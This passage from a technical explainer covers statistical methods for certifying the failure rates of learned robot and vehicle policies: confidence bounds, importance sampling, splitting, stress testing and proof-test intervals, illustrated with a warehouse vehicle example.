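5. The buyer computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each cell. To be 90% confident in all nine bounds together, the buyer divides the 10% error equally among them, which leaves about 1.1% per cell. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction.
6. The buyer accepts the cells whose bound is at most 5%. Together they form a map of the conditions that the certificate covers, known as the operational design domain.

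The experiments used four training methods on three simulated tasks, which gave 12 policies. Only two passed without noise, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a standard training algorithm with the multiplier method. Without the multiplier, the same algorithm trained a four-legged robot that finished 98.5% of its episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8% of them.

The next table shows how the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies held up. The percentages are observed failure rates under bell-shaped random noise.

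| Condition | Four-legged robot | Point robot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.8%, accepted | 2.9%, accepted | 4.6%, rejected |
| 10% noise on actions | 36.0%, rejected | 3.0%, accepted | 4.4%, accepted |
| 5% noise on sensors | 92.0%, rejected | 38.9%, rejected | 74.1%, rejected |
| Cells accepted out of nine | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Sensor noise badly degraded every policy. The point robot, a simple machine that has to reach a goal, tolerated noisy actions well but failed 13 times as often when its sensor readings were 5% noisy. A buyer who tested it only under perfect conditions would have approved it without discovering this weakness.

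The procedure rejected the car without noise, where its bound of 5.10% narrowly missed the 5% ceiling, but accepted it with noisy actions. The noise probably did not help, because the car's failure rates in those cells were between 4.4% and 4.6%, and differences that small arise by chance in samples of 10,000. The car's failure rate is too close to the ceiling for the map to be stable. If the buyer had not divided the error among nine cells, the bound without noise would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed.

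GS and colleagues also ran what they call an adversarial test, with disturbances of up to 6%. The point robot passed in all nine cells, with failure rates near 3%. Random sensor noise of 5% had raised the failure rate to 39%, so the adversarial test was evidently the easier of the two, and a buyer should not take reassurance from its name.

The map covers only the nine settings tested. If the warehouse vehicle's sensors turn out to have 3% noise, the operator has bounds for 0% and 5% and has to assume something about the noise levels in between. The procedure's guarantee on average reward is weaker still. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of possible rewards, and for the car the resulting margin was 300 points, compared with an average reward of 23.

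### Repeated checks and repeated attempts

The warehouse runs a check every month. If each of 12 independent checks has a 5% chance of passing a policy that should fail, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

That figure applies when a bad policy faces every check. This is a danger if a supplier delivers a new version each month, or resubmits a rejected policy until it passes. The figure matters less for a single bad policy that passes one check and stays unchanged, because it will probably fail the next one.

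The operator can bring the total back to 5% by allowing each check an error of 0.05/12, or about 0.4%. Each check then needs 5.5/p failure-free episodes instead of 3.0/p, which for a ceiling of 0.001 means 5,478 trips instead of 2,995. This number grows slowly as checks are added, and over ten years of monthly checks, each would need 7.8/p.

Repeating the test makes a good policy likely to fail at least once. A policy ten times safer than the ceiling passes a single 2,995-trip test 74% of the time, but it passes 12 in a row only 3% of the time. Requiring longer runs without a failure makes this worse. Running more trips and allowing a few failures works better. A test that allows up to three failures in about 7,750 trips has the same 5% error. The good policy passes this test 99% of the time, and it passes 12 in a row 91% of the time. Each test would take one vehicle 39 days, so the operator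 would have to use several vehicles or a simulator.

Choosing the best of many candidates is also a form of repeated testing. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (Vielmetti, Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) describes a planner for a vehicle that must cross an area where eight installations may fire homing projectiles at it. The planner simulates each candidate plan 256 times and discards it if the exact binomial bound on its failure probability exceeds 50%. The theorem behind the bound covers one fixed candidate, but a search proposes 200,000, one per iteration. Dividing a 5% error among them would raise the number of runs needed for a zero-failure test to 15.2/p. Vielmetti and colleagues instead ran their final plans through 1,000 new simulations, which took less computation.

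### What the count takes for granted

All of these numbers assume that the episodes are independent, that test conditions match the conditions of use, and that the policy stays fixed.

Independent trips are hard to arrange in a warehouse, though easy in a simulator. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in 20, at random, and the vehicle fails on 2% of trips on wet days and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, so if trips were independent, it would pass a 3,000-trip test only 5% of the time. But those trips take 15 days, and there is a good chance that all 15 are dry, so the vehicle passes 47% of the time. Failures that cluster by day, aisle or vehicle are a sign of this problem. A tester who sees such clusters should spread the test over more days and count days as well as trips.

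*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies how much confidence remains when the assessor cannot rule out correlation between tests. In its driverless-car example, confidence in the bound can grow towards 100% when the record includes some failures. A plausible reason is that scattered failures are evidence that the tests are not all repeating one another, which an unbroken run of successes cannot provide.

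A mismatch between test and use can be just as damaging. When GS and colleagues made what they call mild changes to the layout of the car's surroundings, the failure rate of the TRPO-Lagrangian car rose from 4.6% to 18.9%. The rate for a version trained without a safety penalty rose from 19.5% to 90.9%. Moving the racks in a warehouse is a similar change. The operator can detect a mismatch before anything fails by comparing the loads, speeds, lighting and layouts in the vehicle's logs with those in the test. Matching them in the first place takes a lot of resources because, as *Physical AI* notes, real trials require time, equipment and often human effort to supervise and reset the robot.

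A change of policy does not show up in the failure count, and only a record of software versions reveals it. Strictly, the count of failure-free episodes restarts at zero after such a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) surveys methods that carry evidence over from the old version to the new one, but some of them require an argument that the change was an improvement.

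The tester must also recognise each failure. If the warehouse's detector found only 65% of failures, like one of Bedi's two detectors, a bound of 0.1% on the rate of recorded failures would mean a bound of about 0.15% on the real rate. Salako and Muhammad discuss a harder case, in which a monitor brakes the vehicle when it predicts danger. If no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and the assessor has to work out what would have happened without it. They also show that when a log doesn't record the type of each failure, such as false alarm or missed danger, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

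### Rates too low to test

Engineers in aviation and other life-critical fields want failure probabilities around 10⁻⁹, and the table suggests why testing cannot establish them. The classic statement of the problem is Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

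Fixing bugs as testing finds them can take too long to reach the 10⁻⁹ target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from successive fixes, using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the target requires about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted trend, the developers would reach it after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years.

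Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. If two separately written programs each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But this figure depends on independence, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates.

They found one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs and can run much faster than real time in testing. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per 10 hours takes 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. Simulators and large computing clusters make it more relevant to learned policies. If a simulator ran one warehouse trip in a tenth of a second, 1,000 copies would finish three billion trips in three and a half days. But the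 resulting bound would apply only to the simulated vehicle, and nobody can claim that a simulator matches a real warehouse to one part in a billion. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs but has the same limitation.

Road deaths are similarly rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3.0 divided by that rate) without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide this evidence before the cars went on sale. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Paddock in *Automotive Fleet*.

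Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of its own safety record covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June, about as many as the RAND figure requires. But that figure assumes that nobody dies in those miles and that the car does not change. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a developer that keeps updating its software is not testing one fixed policy. Waymo also drove these miles after its cars had entered service, as Kalra and Paddock had expected.

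### Combining tests with earlier evidence

An operator usually has some evidence about the failure rate before testing begins. The vehicle may have an emergency brake with simple, fully verified software, or years of simulated driving behind it. Bayesian methods can use such evidence to choose a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which they then update with the test results. This gives the probability that the failure rate is below the ceiling, given the prior. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence level as this probability.

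The difficulty is choosing the prior, because it largely determines the answer when the test produces few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies much less than a full distribution. In the version presented in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

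For a test without failures, that prior has only two points. It places probability θ exactly at the target and the rest just above the claimed ceiling p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of failure-free miles needed to reach a probability c that the rate is below p:

n = ln[(1 − θ) × c / (θ × (1 − c))] / (p − ε), approximately.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND problem, with a target 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, and one who is 50% sure needs 273 million, almost the same as in the classical calculation.

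The reduction in testing is justified only if the assessor's 90% confidence is justified. Testing that belief directly would take about 27 billion miles without a death, so it has to rest on arguments about the design. At 95% confidence, the formula requires no testing. No amount of testing can support a ceiling below the target, because the assessor's only claim about lower rates is that they are possible.

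The method is more convincing at modest failure rates, where other evidence can reasonably support the prior. Zhao and colleagues consider a robot that inspects offshore rigs, with a ceiling of 10⁻³ failures per mile and a target of 10⁻⁴. An assessor who is 90% sure of the target needs about 830 miles without a failure, while the classical test needs 2,995. The warehouse vehicle has a similar ceiling, and an operator could check a target of 10⁻⁴ overnight in a good simulator.

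Failures quickly undo this advantage. In the road-death example, the assessor also assumes that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. After a single death, the least favourable prior puts its "good" probability at that near-perfect rate instead of at the target. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so under this prior it is strong evidence that the car is not good. In the formula of Zhao and colleagues, with the same 90% belief, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, more than three times the classical requirement.

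## Estimating failure rates too low for ordinary testing

A test without failures can show that a failure rate is below some bound, but not how far below. To compare two versions of a policy, or to know how much margin a version has, an operator needs an estimate of the rate itself. Ordinary simulation needs many runs to produce that estimate, because nearly every run ends without a failure.

If a policy fails with probability p and the tester simulates N runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

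√[(1 − p)/(pN)].

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the square of this quantity and notes that the number of runs needed is proportional to 1/p. For a relative error of 10%, a tester needs to observe about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, that takes about 10⁸ runs, or 116 days of computing at 0.1 seconds per run.

Ordinary testing takes inconveniently many runs even at much higher failure rates. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, to walk over bumps and hollows. A run counted as a failure if the robot fell, struck its body or thigh hard, got stuck or ran out of time. The original policy failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so it took about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and would have taken about 280,000 to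 see 100. They wanted to compare several policies, each of which would have needed a similar number of runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If the simulator produces wet floors 50 times as often as the warehouse does, a failure on a wet floor counts as one fiftieth of a failure. In general, let P(x) be the real probability of a set of conditions x, and Q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. The estimate is

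estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the weight of the run. On average the estimate equals the true rate, provided that Q gives some probability to every failure that can really happen.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle tips over whenever a sideways disturbance exceeds 5, and the disturbance follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. In 10,000 ordinary draws, the tester has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures.

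Now the tester draws from a bell curve centred at 5 instead of 0. About half the draws are failures, and the weight of a draw x is e^(12.5 − 5x). A draw of exactly 5 counts as 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ of a failure, and a draw of 6, which is much rarer in reality, counts as 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 draws, the typical error of the estimate is about 2.4%. Ordinary simulation would need about six billion draws to reach the same error.

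This example is easy because we know where the failures are. In principle, a perfect sampler would draw only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that nobody can build one in practice because its formula contains the failure probability that the tester is trying to find. Practical methods approximate this sampler, usually by learning from failures they have already found.

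For the Go2, He and colleagues trained a small network to score how likely each of 10,000 combinations of bump position, size and height was to make the robot fail from its current state. When some terrain scored as risky enough, the sampler favoured it, but always kept a small probability of choosing other terrain. They tested the original policy and an improved one on about 120,000 runs each, and estimated that the failure rate had dropped from 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴. The original policy failed at least 681 times in the matched runs, compared with the roughly 43 failures that ordinary sampling would have produced.

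An estimate based on many failures can still be poor if the weights are very unequal. When the sampler changes the conditions at every step, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step. Over 30 steps, ratios of 1.2 multiply to 237 and ratios of 0.8 to about 0.001, so a few runs can make up most of the total. Testers measure this imbalance with the effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², where W is the weight of a run. It equals the number of runs if all the weights are equal, and it approaches 1 if a single run has nearly all the weight.

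### Splitting

Splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. The tester chooses a score for how close a run came to failing. For collisions, the score could be the vehicle's smallest distance from a person during the run.

The tester starts with 1,000 ordinary simulated trips and picks the 100 that came closest to a collision, for example those within 2 metres. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100, such as a slightly earlier pedestrian or a slightly slicker floor, to produce 900 new trips, rejecting any change that takes a trip back outside 2 metres. All 1,000 trips now come within 2 metres. The tester picks the closest 100 again and repeats the process with a shorter distance each time, until the threshold is contact.

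Each level has a probability of 0.1 given the level before, so six levels give

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

This takes about 5,500 runs. If the errors at the six levels were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. Ordinary simulation would need 18.5 million runs to match that. The real error is larger because the new trips resemble the ones they came from. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) cites earlier work that found level probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3 efficient.

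With splitting, the tester doesn't have to design a sampler, but the method depends heavily on the score. Distance works as a score if most collisions develop from near misses. If the vehicle collides because its software freezes at full speed, a trip that passed within half a metre of someone is no closer to a freeze than any other trip, so the levels don't help find these failures. The number of uncertain conditions also matters. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques and regard scenarios with very many variables as a key limitation.

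### Finding failures without measuring their rate

Some methods only look for failures. Adaptive stress testing trains a second policy to make the first one fail. The second policy's actions are disturbances, such as errors in the vehicle's estimate of where a pedestrian is. It receives more reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones. If the run ends without a collision, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the vehicle missed the pedestrian.

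Diffusion-based failure sampling uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce whole sequences of disturbances. In each round, the method simulates a batch of these sequences, keeps the most dangerous and retrains the model on them. Because the model learns a distribution instead of a single strategy, the method tends to find a wider variety of failures.

In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues published *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, which reports what they describe as the first tests of both methods on a commercial driving system. A simulated truck from Torc Robotics had to respond to a vehicle cutting into its lane while noise distorted its estimate of that vehicle's position. In ordinary simulations, a simple academic driving model crashed 40.1% of the time, while the commercial system had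 no crashes in 2,000 runs.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | none | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but they followed a similar pattern and needed much less likely noise. The diffusion method's nine collisions, from 300 test runs, were more plausible and more varied. By the study's braking criterion, the truck could not have avoided four of the nine, and the other five were planner errors. Those five may help an engineer fix the truck more than hundreds of similar crashes would.

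The 94.6% and 3.1% figures depend on how hard the search pushed the noise towards a collision, so neither is the truck's failure rate. Only the ordinary runs bound that rate directly. With no failures in 2,000 runs, the upper bound is 0.15% at 95% confidence, for this manoeuvre with this noise.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) illustrates the difference with an aircraft's terrain warning. A test may find a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which the warning sounds too late. This proves that the fault exists, but the certification authority also needs to know how often the fleet meets that combination. To estimate the failure rate from a search, the tester must know the probability of each disturbance under both the real distribution and the search, and the search must not rule out any real failure. A search that has settled on one pattern samples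 poorly, but the failures it finds are a good starting point for designing a better sampler.

### Combining proof with sampling

Sampling effort is wasted on conditions that an engineer can prove safe. Suppose a proof covers everything except a fraction w of cases, weighted by how often they occur. Then

total failure rate = w × failure rate in the remainder.

With w = 10⁻⁴ and a ceiling of 10⁻⁹, the failure probability within the remainder only has to be at most 10⁻⁵. Under the usual bound for a test without failures, the tester then needs about 3 × 10⁵ runs from the remainder, instead of 3 × 10⁹ from all conditions. If w is below 10⁻⁹, the tester needs no runs, because the policy could fail in every remaining case and still meet the ceiling. If the proof leaves a small failure probability in the cases it covers, as a supermartingale certificate usually does, the tester has to add that probability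 to the total.

Ray and Thakkar built a tool that divides the work in this way for ordinary computer programs. In their opening example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.6% of real inputs. An automatic prover shows in one step that all smaller inputs are safe. It cannot resolve the rest, so the tool samples from those, and each sample is as informative as 176 from the full range.

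In a test on a program that classifies server loads, the tool needed about 520 runs to determine whether the true rate, 0.67%, was above or below a given threshold. Ordinary sampling could not determine this within 200,000 runs when the threshold was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate. The tool did less well on 126 standard benchmark programs. It gave exact answers for 59 of them, which sampling alone cannot do, but ordinary sampling had the narrower margin of error on the median program.

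These programs use simple integer arithmetic, which is far easier to reason about than a neural network. An operator might still prove something useful about the components around the network, such as that a separate emergency brake always stops the vehicle if nobody comes within 3 metres. The tester would then simulate only trips on which somebody comes that close.

The saving depends on knowing w. If the operator believes people come within 3 metres on one trip in 10,000, but the true figure is one in 1,000, correcting the estimate raises the certified ceiling from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. Ray and Thakkar assume the input distribution is known exactly and leave the case in which it is estimated from data to future work.

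### Failure modes that the sampler never visits

The most dangerous error in importance sampling produces a low estimate with a narrow error bar. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example also tips over when the disturbance is below −4, a push from the other side. Such a disturbance is more than 100 times as likely as one above 5, so the true failure rate is now 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

A tester who knows only about the first failure still draws from the bell curve centred at 5, which produces a value below −4 about once in 10¹⁹ draws. After 10,000 draws the estimate is again 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with an apparent error of 2.4%, but the true rate is 110 times higher. The formula is still correct on average, but only because a draw below −4 would have a weight of at least 10¹⁴.

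Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. The estimate settles on the probability of only the failures that the sampler targets, while the usual measure of error very probably stays small enough to look acceptable. Effective sample size may not reveal the problem either, because it can reflect a few enormous weights only if they are sampled.

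Methods that learn where to sample can make the same mistake. Helal and Elvira tested several on a problem with four separate failure regions, and an established method found only the two that contained the most likely failures. Another problem had one failure region but 80 uncertain variables. A form of subset simulation estimated its failure rate as 5.6 × 10⁻¹², when the true value was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The estimates varied by about 50% from one repetition to the next, so their spread did not show that they were 40 million times too low.

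### Defences against missed failures

A tester who knows all the failure regions can correct the estimate by sampling from a mixture that covers each of them. Arief and colleagues give each region its own part of the mixture, centred on the most likely failure in that region. In the example, drawing half the values around 5 and half around −4 brings the estimate back to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an error of about 3% after 10,000 draws.

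Finding the regions is harder. Helal and Elvira run several samplers at once and weight each draw against the whole mixture, which makes the samplers less likely to cluster in one place. Their method found all four regions in the first problem and came within about 10% of the true rate in the 80-variable problem. But it needs at least as many samplers as regions, and the tester does not know the number of regions in advance. Repeated searches by adaptive stress testing or diffusion-based sampling, each from a different starting point, could suggest where to place the samplers.

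A more cautious approach is to deliberately overestimate the failure region. Arief and colleagues train a network to separate failures from safe runs, then move its boundary outwards until the network cannot classify a failure as safe. Sampling from this enlarged region gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is guaranteed only if making conditions worse in every respect never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for heavier loads and slicker floors, but it may be false for speed, because a faster vehicle can clear a crossing before the pedestrian arrives.

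A defensive mixture keeps part of the sample ordinary. If a fraction α of the draws comes from the special sampler and the rest from the real distribution, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With the weights capped, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (April 2026), could prove an upper bound that holds at a stated confidence level for a finite number of runs:

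bound = Z + √[2V ln(2/δ)/N] + 7W ln(2/δ)/[3(N − 1)].

Here Z is the estimated rate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, W is the cap on the weights, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The bound holds even if the sampler misses a failure mode. In the example with two kinds of failure, 10,000 draws from a half-and-half mixture would miss the second kind 85% of the time. The estimate would then be far too low, but the bound would be at least 0.17%, which is above the true rate of 0.0032%.

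This safety requires the last term, which loosens the bound by about 8.6W/N at 95% confidence. Since W is always above 1, certifying a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes at least 8.6 million runs, while an ordinary test without failures takes 3 million. The method is better suited to higher rates, where ordinary tests would contain many failures. Dietrich and colleagues tried it on two simulated systems with failure rates near 1%. For a small drone with a true rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling.

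All these methods are limited because N ordinary runs can rule out an unknown failure mode only if its rate is above roughly 3/N. In the example, 100,000 ordinary runs would have had a 96% chance of exposing the second kind of failure, so they are worth doing as a check. But if a tester runs 100,000 ordinary trips and then uses importance sampling to claim a rate of 10⁻⁷, the tester has to argue from how the vehicle works that no unknown mode has a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵.

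### The gap between simulator and world

Estimates of very low failure rates are especially sensitive to the distribution of conditions used in the simulator, because they depend on the extremes of that distribution. If the standard deviation of the sideways disturbance is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability that the disturbance exceeds 5 rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. A 10% error in the standard deviation therefore makes the estimate wrong by a factor of almost ten, although its error bar is still 2.4%.

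The assumed physics can also be wrong. Dietrich and colleagues took a set of starting positions and speeds from which a car braking at 8 m/s² should always be able to stop behind the one in front. When they simulated braking at 3 m/s², which they call typical of highway driving, 0.85% of those starts ended in a collision.

Some events may be missing from the simulator. If an unmodelled event makes the warehouse vehicle crash on one trip in 100,000, the real failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵, even if the tester has shown that the simulated rate is 10⁻⁶. Over the 6,000 trips between checks, that event alone would have about a 6% chance of causing at least one crash.

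One partial remedy is to use pessimistic assumptions. Warner and colleagues used the largest noise that a sensor specification allows instead of measuring the truck's real sensor noise, so any sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. This deals with one uncertain input, but they did not examine the wider gap between simulation and reality.

Importance sampling also works on real machines, where it can reduce the number of expensive trials needed. He and colleagues tested a robot arm putting a banana on a plate, choosing difficult object positions more often and weighting the results to correct for this. After 50 trials, they estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. The effective sample size was only about 12. Real trials on this scale can expose a simulator that is badly wrong, but they cannot confirm a rate of one in a million.

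For language models the simulator problem is smaller, because the tester can run the actual model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces a rare output in response to a fixed prompt. They adjust a copy of the model's weights to make the output more common, sample from the copy, and reweight by how likely the original was to produce each text. They studied more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For one family of events rarer than 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the cost of training the copy. The estimates were still rough. For a typical event on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates, each made from 128 samples, fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The altered copy can also miss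 some of the ways the original model produces the output, so the method can still give a confident underestimate.

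## Computing the risk between two checks and choosing the interval

Testing and simulation give the operator an upper bound on the failure probability of one trip, but the operator needs to know the risk over all 6,000 trips before the next check. The conversion takes one line of arithmetic if nothing changes during those trips. If something changes unnoticed, the risk also depends on when the change happens and how soon it does harm.

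### From one trip to 6,000

Let p be the failure probability of each trip and n the number of trips in the interval. By the union bound,

interval risk ≤ n × p,

however the trips are related. If the trips are independent, the vehicle completes all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

interval risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure probability per trip | Expected failures in 6,000 trips | Interval risk if trips are independent |
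|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6 | 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.006 | 0.6% |

A vehicle with a valid certificate that its failure probability is at most 10⁻³ per trip may therefore be almost certain to fail before the next check. Keeping the interval risk at 1% requires a failure probability of no more than about 1 in 600,000 per trip.

Dependence between trips can raise or lower the risk of a failure between two checks, just as dependence between steps can for a single trip. If each trip has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failure, the risk can range from 0.01%, if the trips in an interval either all fail or all succeed, to 60%, if no interval contains more than one failure.

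Even if trips are not independent, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is still an upper bound if the next trip's failure probability is at most p after every possible failure-free history. Ordinary testing does not establish this, because it measures the average failure probability. In the earlier example of a floor that is wet on one day in 20, a trip that follows another on the same wet day is 20 times as likely to fail as the average trip.

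### The cost of certifying a whole interval

To certify an interval risk of ε, the operator has to show that p is at most about ε/n. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3/p trips without a failure, or 3n/ε. The operator therefore needs about 3/ε times as many failure-free trips as the interval contains.

| Interval risk to certify | Failure-free intervals needed | Trips | Time for one vehicle |
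|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 26,000 | 130 days |
| 10% | 28 | 171,000 | 2.3 years |
| 5% | 58 | 350,000 | 4.8 years |
| 1% | 298 | 1.79 million | 24.5 years |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 18 million | 246 years |

Shortening the interval reduces the number of trips needed only because the claim then covers less time. A risk of 1% a month adds up to 11% over a year, and a risk of 1% a day adds up to 97%. To certify a risk of 1% a year, the operator needs 298 vehicle-years without a failure, however often the checks take place.

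After a single failure-free month, the operator can say very little about the next one. The upper bound on p is the value at which a month has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so at that value the next month has a 95% chance of at least one failure.

A Bayesian calculation gives a less extreme answer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if an assessor has no other evidence, a failure-free record gives roughly even odds of an equally long failure-free continuation. One way to derive this is to treat every value of p as equally likely before testing. After N trips without a failure, the probability that the next n trips also go without one is

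(N + 1)/(N + n + 1).

With 6,000 trips in both periods, this is almost exactly 50%. For a 99% chance of a month without failures, the operator needs a record 99 months long, or about eight years for one vehicle. This is a third of the classical requirement because the calculation averages over the possible failure rates, whereas the classical bound has to hold with 95% confidence.

The 50% probability depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that puts more weight on very low failure rates, gives 71%. Strong evidence about the design could raise the probability much further.

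### Faults that stay hidden until the next check

These calculations assume that the vehicle is as safe on day 30 as on day 1, but hidden faults make later trips more dangerous than earlier ones. Engineers have long dealt with this problem in safety equipment, such as an emergency brake, which may sit idle for months before anyone needs it.

Suppose faults arise at a constant rate λ, and a test at the end of each interval τ finds and repairs them. The probability that the equipment is in a failed state at time t is then

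1 − e^(−λt), or about λt.

It rises from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one, and its average is about λτ/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, consider a component with a fault rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test. On average, about 56 tests would pass before one found a fault. The probability that the component is in a failed state averages 0.0088 over the year, which meets a ceiling of 0.01. But this probability rises between tests. It passes 0.01 after 5,000 hours and reaches about 0.0175 by the end of the year, so the component is over the ceiling for the last 43% of the year.

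The international standard for electronic safety equipment permits this. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes the standard's description of the failure probability as a saw-tooth curve that peaks just before each test. However, the standard's safety levels for rarely used equipment limit only the average probability. The component's average of 0.0088 is within the range for level 2, 0.001 to 0.01.

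When a test finds that the component has failed, the fault has been present for half the test interval on average. If a monthly check finds that the warehouse vehicle's emergency brake has failed, the vehicle has probably made about 3,000 trips without it.

The average also leaves out brakes that respond but do the wrong thing. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes equipment that cannot respond from software that runs but gives a wrong result. In the usual model, software has a constant failure probability per demand, which a periodic test does not reset. If a learned controller mishandles one emergency in 500, adding this 0.002 to the 0.0088 gives about 0.011, so the brake no longer meets the ceiling even on average.

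### Duplicated equipment

A second brake reduces the average risk considerably. If the two brakes fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is about (λt)². This rises to (λτ)² at the end of the interval, which is three times the average. For the component above, the average is about 0.0001 and the peak is 0.0003. With a single component the peak is only twice the average, so when equipment is duplicated, a limit on the average gives even less protection late in the interval.

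The calculation is also very sensitive to shared causes. Suppose 10% of faults disable both brakes at once, for example because the brakes share a power supply. Lundteigen and Rausand treat such faults as an extra component with its own fault rate, here 0.1λ. This adds 0.1λτ/2, or about 0.0009, to the average, raising it almost tenfold.

Two copies of the same learned policy are an extreme case of this. They have the same weights, so if one copy fails to recognise a pedestrian, the other is likely to fail too. Running the second copy on a separate computer protects against hardware failure but hardly at all against flaws in the policy.

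### Tests that miss some faults

The saw-tooth curve returns to zero only if the test finds every fault. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, list common reasons why tests fall short, such as testing outside normal operating conditions or failing to check that a valve closes fully. If a test finds a fraction C of faults, and a complete overhaul finds the rest after a longer time T, the average is about

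C × λτ/2 + (1 − C) × λT/2.

Green and Bell calculated the average probability that a component has an undetected fault, given a fault rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a yearly test. Over ten years, this average is 0.00044 if the test finds every fault, 0.00083 if it finds 90% and 0.0024 if it finds half.

Testing more often reduces only the first part of the sum. With 90% coverage, testing twice a year would lower the ten-year average from 0.00083 to about 0.00064. Even constant testing could not lower it below 0.00044, because the remaining 10% of faults stay until the overhaul.

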